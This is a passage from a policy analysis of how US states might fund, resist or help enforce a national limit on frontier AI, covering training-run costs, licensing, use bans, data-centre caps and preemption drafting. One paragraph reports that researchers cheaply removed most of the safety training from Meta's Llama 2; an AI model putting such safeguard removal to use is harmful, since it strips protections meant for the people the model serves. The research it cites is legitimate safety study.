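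The federal government pays for too little AI development to slow it by withholding money, so none of these proposals is a funding limit. None is close to becoming law. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Trump can veto any bill until January 2029.

### What a state would have to spend

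California's safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the cost of a run that size is a lower limit on what a state would need to spend to compete. An Nvidia H100, a widely used though ageing AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A run ten times as large would cost about $1.4 billion.

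The final training run is only part of the cost of developing an AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released. A state that paid for a single run, without paying for the staff and the failed attempts that come first, would probably get a poor model.

Companies spend far more than this on buildings and chips. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. The midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's forecasts were $180 billion and $125 billion, and Microsoft was spending at a rate of about $150 billion a year. Together these come to about $655 billion a year, or $75 million an hour, although not all of it goes to AI.

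| State money | Amount | Runs of 10^27 operations it would pay for | Equivalent in the four companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI in New York, average year | $50 million | 0.04 | 40 minutes |
| Proposition 71, planned yearly grants | $300 million | 0.2 | 4 hours |
| CIRM's research budget for 2026–27 | $662 million | 0.5 | 9 hours |
| Virginia's data centre tax exemptions, fiscal 2025 | $1.6 billion | 1.1 | 21 hours |
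| Proposition 71, whole bond | $3 billion | 2.1 | 40 hours |
| SB 895, whole bond if voters approve it | $7.5 billion | 5.4 | 100 hours |

Renting chips would also become difficult if the state were defying a federal rule. A cloud company that rented them to an unlicensed developer would risk penalties, so the state would have to buy them. At $30,000 each, the 32,000 chips needed to finish the smaller run in 90 days would cost about $1 billion, and those for the larger run would cost nearly $10 billion. California's stem cell programme could match a large share of the funding Washington withheld because that funding was tens of millions of dollars a year, but even the richest state would be a minor participant in frontier AI.

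### Withdrawn federal research money

A state could lawfully replace federal grants for AI research, and some could afford to. The National Science Foundation says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research. If a fifth of that went to California, the state would need about $140 million a year to replace it, less than half of what Proposition 71 planned to spend each year on stem cells. New York could distribute its replacement funding through Empire AI.

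But replacing federal funding with state funding would hardly affect the pace of AI. Civilian federal agencies spend about $3 billion a year on AI research, and the four companies' capital spending is more than 200 times that. When Bush limited funding for embryonic stem cell research, private funding only roughly matched federal funding, and no industry was selling the results. Companies develop frontier AI with their own money and sell it to customers, so they could continue under a funding limit.

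A limit on national funding might even make AI less safe. University scientists do some of the research on testing and understanding models that companies have less commercial reason to fund. They would lose their grants while companies continued to develop AI. A state that replaced those grants would be preserving safety research.

A spending condition could reach further than a plain funding limit. Congress could, for instance, deny all federal contracts to any company that trained a model without an audit. No state could replace the Pentagon as a customer, so this would hurt companies that sell a lot to the government, but a developer with few federal contracts could ignore it.

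### A licence for large training runs

If Congress required a licence for large training runs, a state could support a company's application and offer it land, but could not issue the licence. A state university would also need a licence if the law covered public and private developers alike, which the sponsors would need to state explicitly. In Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens (2000), the Supreme Court relied on a long-standing presumption that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include a state. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a ban on what any "person or entity" may do. That wording invites a dispute over whether states are covered, which a few words about state agencies would prevent.

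Federal officers would need little help to find the sites. The 32,000 chips in the smaller run use about 45 megawatts, including cooling. The larger run needs about 450 megawatts, as much as 350,000 American homes. Buildings that use this much power appear in satellite images and utility records, and a handful of companies design the chips inside them. The licensing agency would deal with perhaps a dozen developers, all with lawyers, investors and known addresses, whereas federal agents trying to close the cannabis trade faced thousands of shops and growers whom state police had stopped pursuing.

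It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a model and answer customers' questions, and a developer could split a training run between several sites, though it would run more slowly. An inspector therefore needs access to computer logs and staff. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement to restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the United States and China do not trust each other. Verification is easier for a government supervising its own companies, since it can penalize them for withholding records and protect employees who report violations.

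The bigger weakness is that training gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years. The cost would drop from $1.4 billion to about $50 million, and the run would need no licence under a 10^26 threshold.

If a state took 52 months to act, as the first state did on stem cells, a training run that costs $1.4 billion today would by then cost about $12 million, which almost any state could afford. But the state would be paying for a copy of an old model, and licensed companies would have moved on to stronger ones.

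Amodei's preference for capability thresholds avoids part of this problem, because a dangerous model stays dangerous however cheaply someone trained it. But an agency can test capabilities only once a model exists, whereas it can count chips before a training run starts. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence has the same problem more acutely, because a developer might learn that a system met the legal definition only after building it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) suggests spending as another measure. The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" to include training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for them. Auditors know how to check spending, but a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient.

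A licensing rule for frontier training would probably hold against state opposition for at least its first two or three years. After that, its survival would depend on whether Congress or the agency kept adjusting the threshold. The waiting period is different because it governs what researchers do inside a company, which only evaluators and whistleblowers can see. States could do little to help a company evade it or to catch a company that did.

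### A ban on one use of AI

Suppose Congress banned AI systems from renewing prescriptions without a doctor. Doctronic, which does this in Utah, would be breaking federal law, because Utah waived only its own rules. Federal officials could stop it with a letter, because they could easily find the company, its bank and the pharmacies that fill its prescriptions. Utah could afford to subsidise the company, but a subsidy would not protect it from federal enforcement.

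The ban would be far weaker against people who run the software themselves. Several developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download them and run the smaller ones on a gaming computer. Adapting a model is also cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The problem looks similar to cannabis but harder to police, because a grower needs space and several months, while copying a file takes minutes and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

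The federal government has little capacity to enforce a ban on private use of AI. Federal courts sentence about 62,000 people a year for all crimes combined. If one American adult in a thousand used a banned tool at home, there would be more than 260,000 offenders. Such a ban would therefore depend on state and local police as heavily as the cannabis ban did.

Whether states would help enforce a national limit on AI depends on what Congress banned. Nearly every state has its own law against sexual deepfakes, so few would refuse to help enforce a national one. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Because the act mainly targets publication, which happens on a small number of large websites, enforcing it takes fewer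 police than enforcing a ban on making the images at home would. Even with the states' cooperation, a ban on speech must also survive the First Amendment.

A ban on something voters like, such as cheap medical advice or a free tutor, would meet more resistance. Some states might license the service, as Utah has, and others would quietly do nothing to enforce the ban. The ban would probably keep large companies out but leave most private use untouched.

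### A cap on data centres

Congress can regulate the construction of commercial data centres because their owners sell services across the country. A state could approve land and electricity for a new one but could not exempt the builder from a federal cap. Defying the cap would again cost a state too much. By common industry estimates, a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs roughly $40 billion including chips, so California's entire proposed $7.5 billion science bond would buy less than a fifth of a gigawatt.

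A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and builders cannot hide it from satellites. They could try to split it into units below the legal size, but the law could prevent this by counting neighbouring buildings with the same owner as one site. The law's wording matters more if Congress tries to cap data centres indirectly by refusing them grid connections. Most of Texas has its own grid, over which federal energy regulators have much less authority, and builders anywhere can install gas turbines on site.

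A cap on data centers would also limit computing only loosely. Epoch AI has estimated that the amount of work the leading AI chips do per unit of electricity grows by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, an owner who replaced every chip in an existing building after three years could do about 2.7 times as much work with the same power. Owners could also move other kinds of computing out to make room for AI.

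The cap would therefore hold in that few large new sites would open, and states could do little to change that. AI development would continue in existing buildings and abroad, where American companies already have sites. A country seeking the investment could offer more than any American state because the cap would not apply there.

### How states could weaken a limit without paying

States lack money and legal authority, but there is a serious argument that they need neither to undermine a national limit on AI. They overcame the federal ban on medical cannabis by building an industry that members of Congress then wanted to protect, rather than by funding cannabis themselves. AI gives Congress more to protect than cannabis did.

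Most of the jobs data centres support in Virginia are in construction. A cap would end much of that work as soon as current projects finished, so governors and building unions would protest in the first year, before anyone could tell whether the limit had made AI safer. States without data centres have a stake too, because their public pension funds hold shares in the largest technology companies. If a limit lowered the price of those shares, taxpayers would owe the funds more.

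States could also go to court. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), a group of states persuaded the Supreme Court that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to reshape the country's electricity generation through a climate rule. A licensing agency for AI would face the same challenge if it relied on a vaguely worded statute. The law should therefore state that the agency can block a training run, and on what grounds.

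Power and land deals would strengthen those lawsuits. A state that had approved new power plants for a data centre, and let the utility charge customers for them, could argue that a federal limit left households paying for electricity nobody used. Amodei's preferred design would reduce the conflict. Parekh points out that capability thresholds, unlike a cap on compute, would not directly reduce demand for chips. States with data centres would have less reason to fight a rule that let most of the work continue.

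States also have reasons to support a limit. Parekh reports that governors who had campaigned on tougher data centre rules won in November in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Residents who pay higher electricity bills outnumber data centre workers, and the number of workers falls once construction ends.

Medical cannabis campaigners took 18 years, from California's 1996 vote to the 2014 budget rider, to win their first lasting federal protection. AI companies are much richer and could move faster. But they would have to persuade Congress or the agency to change the rule, because they could not operate in public while federal officers ignored them. If a national limit on frontier AI fails, the most likely cause is a regulator that approves every application, or a repeal. Open defiance by a state is much less likely.

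### Provinces, German states and Chinese cities

Governments below the national level fund AI in other countries too, usually in support of national policy. Quebec, Ontario and Alberta each have an AI institute that the federal and provincial governments both fund. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich cost about €500 million. The European Union's computing programme paid half, and the national government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Indian states compete for data centres with cheap land and power. If their national governments restricted AI, a German state would have less room than an American one to loosen the rule, while a Canadian province might challenge a licensing rule as Quebec challenged the one on embryos. Chinese local governments also spend heavily. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers in July 2025 to help companies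 pay for compute, and provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. China is not a federation, so Beijing can order these programmes to stop, and President Xi Jinping asked in 2025 whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power. But such orders do not always work. After Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, China's measured share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero within months, then returned to about a fifth as miners resumed in secret, according to Cambridge University's estimates. Mining machines are small enough to scatter among many buildings, so the episode is a better guide to small AI systems than to frontier training.

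### Drafting choices

According to Parekh, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. The best reason for this is that licensing rules depend on the administration that runs them. If a president who thinks the danger is a hoax appoints the regulator, a state with its own law can still demand a safety plan and penalise a company for breaking it. States also notice new problems before Congress legislates on them.

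The objection is that companies would face several regulators for the same model, and one state could in effect set the rule for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA's campaign for a single national standard, after technology companies lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. The September Senate draft matched the industry's position on this point, pairing the power to block models with an override of state AI laws. LawAI called the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

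The FRONTIER Act has a useful compromise on enforcement. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal penalties alongside the Justice Department. The anti-commandeering rule is no obstacle because they choose to take part. Companies still have only one set of rules to follow, but the compromise does not let a state respond to a danger that the federal rules missed.

Sponsors who want a floor should also write a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. The more subjects a federal law covers, the easier it is for a company to argue that Congress meant to leave nothing to the states.

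Expressly preempting looser state laws would do less to prevent circumvention than it seems to. A federal licensing rule that binds companies already overrides any state permit. Under the sports betting ruling, Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to repeal its own penalties. A court might strike down a clause aimed at state legislatures, along with the rest of the law, as happened in that case.

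Under the Supremacy Clause, a federal law requiring electricity companies to share customers' records with federal inspectors would displace a state law forbidding them to do so. Public utilities, which provide all of Nebraska's electricity, are a harder case because the Supreme Court's decision in Printz v. United States did not settle whether Congress may require states simply to provide information. A reporting duty that applied equally to public and private utilities would have the best chance of being upheld.

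Direct federal inspection would make the limit independent of the states, at a modest cost for frontier training. If 12 developers each had 20 full-time examiners costing $300,000 a year apiece, the annual total would be $72 million, or about an hour of the four companies' capital spending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and Amodei's evaluators, modeled on bank supervision, would work similarly.

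Finding 240 people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary may be harder than paying them. Examiners who hope for a job at the company they inspect may be lenient, and every examiner is another person who could leak the company's secrets. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to admit them. Congress could reduce delays from a similar requirement for AI inspectors by making consent to inspection a condition of the licence. Direct inspection would not help much with small models on home computers, because there are too many places to inspect.

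Congress could offer states money on the condition that they keep their own penalties, share data on large electricity users or lend police to investigations. This is the only lawful way to get an unwilling state to help, and it suits a ban on a widespread use of AI because such a ban would fail without local police.

The sums may be too small, though. If Congress divided the $20 billion of leftover broadband money equally among the states, each would have a one-time sum of about $400 million at stake. Virginia gives up four times as much every year to attract data centres. A threat to withhold enough money to change Virginia's policy could fail the coercion test that the Supreme Court applied to Medicaid. Conditions also have to relate to the purpose of the grant, and a broadband programme has little to do with training frontier models. Money for the electricity grid would be easier to connect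 with a duty to report new data centres, and a state that wanted the money could comply without giving up the industry.
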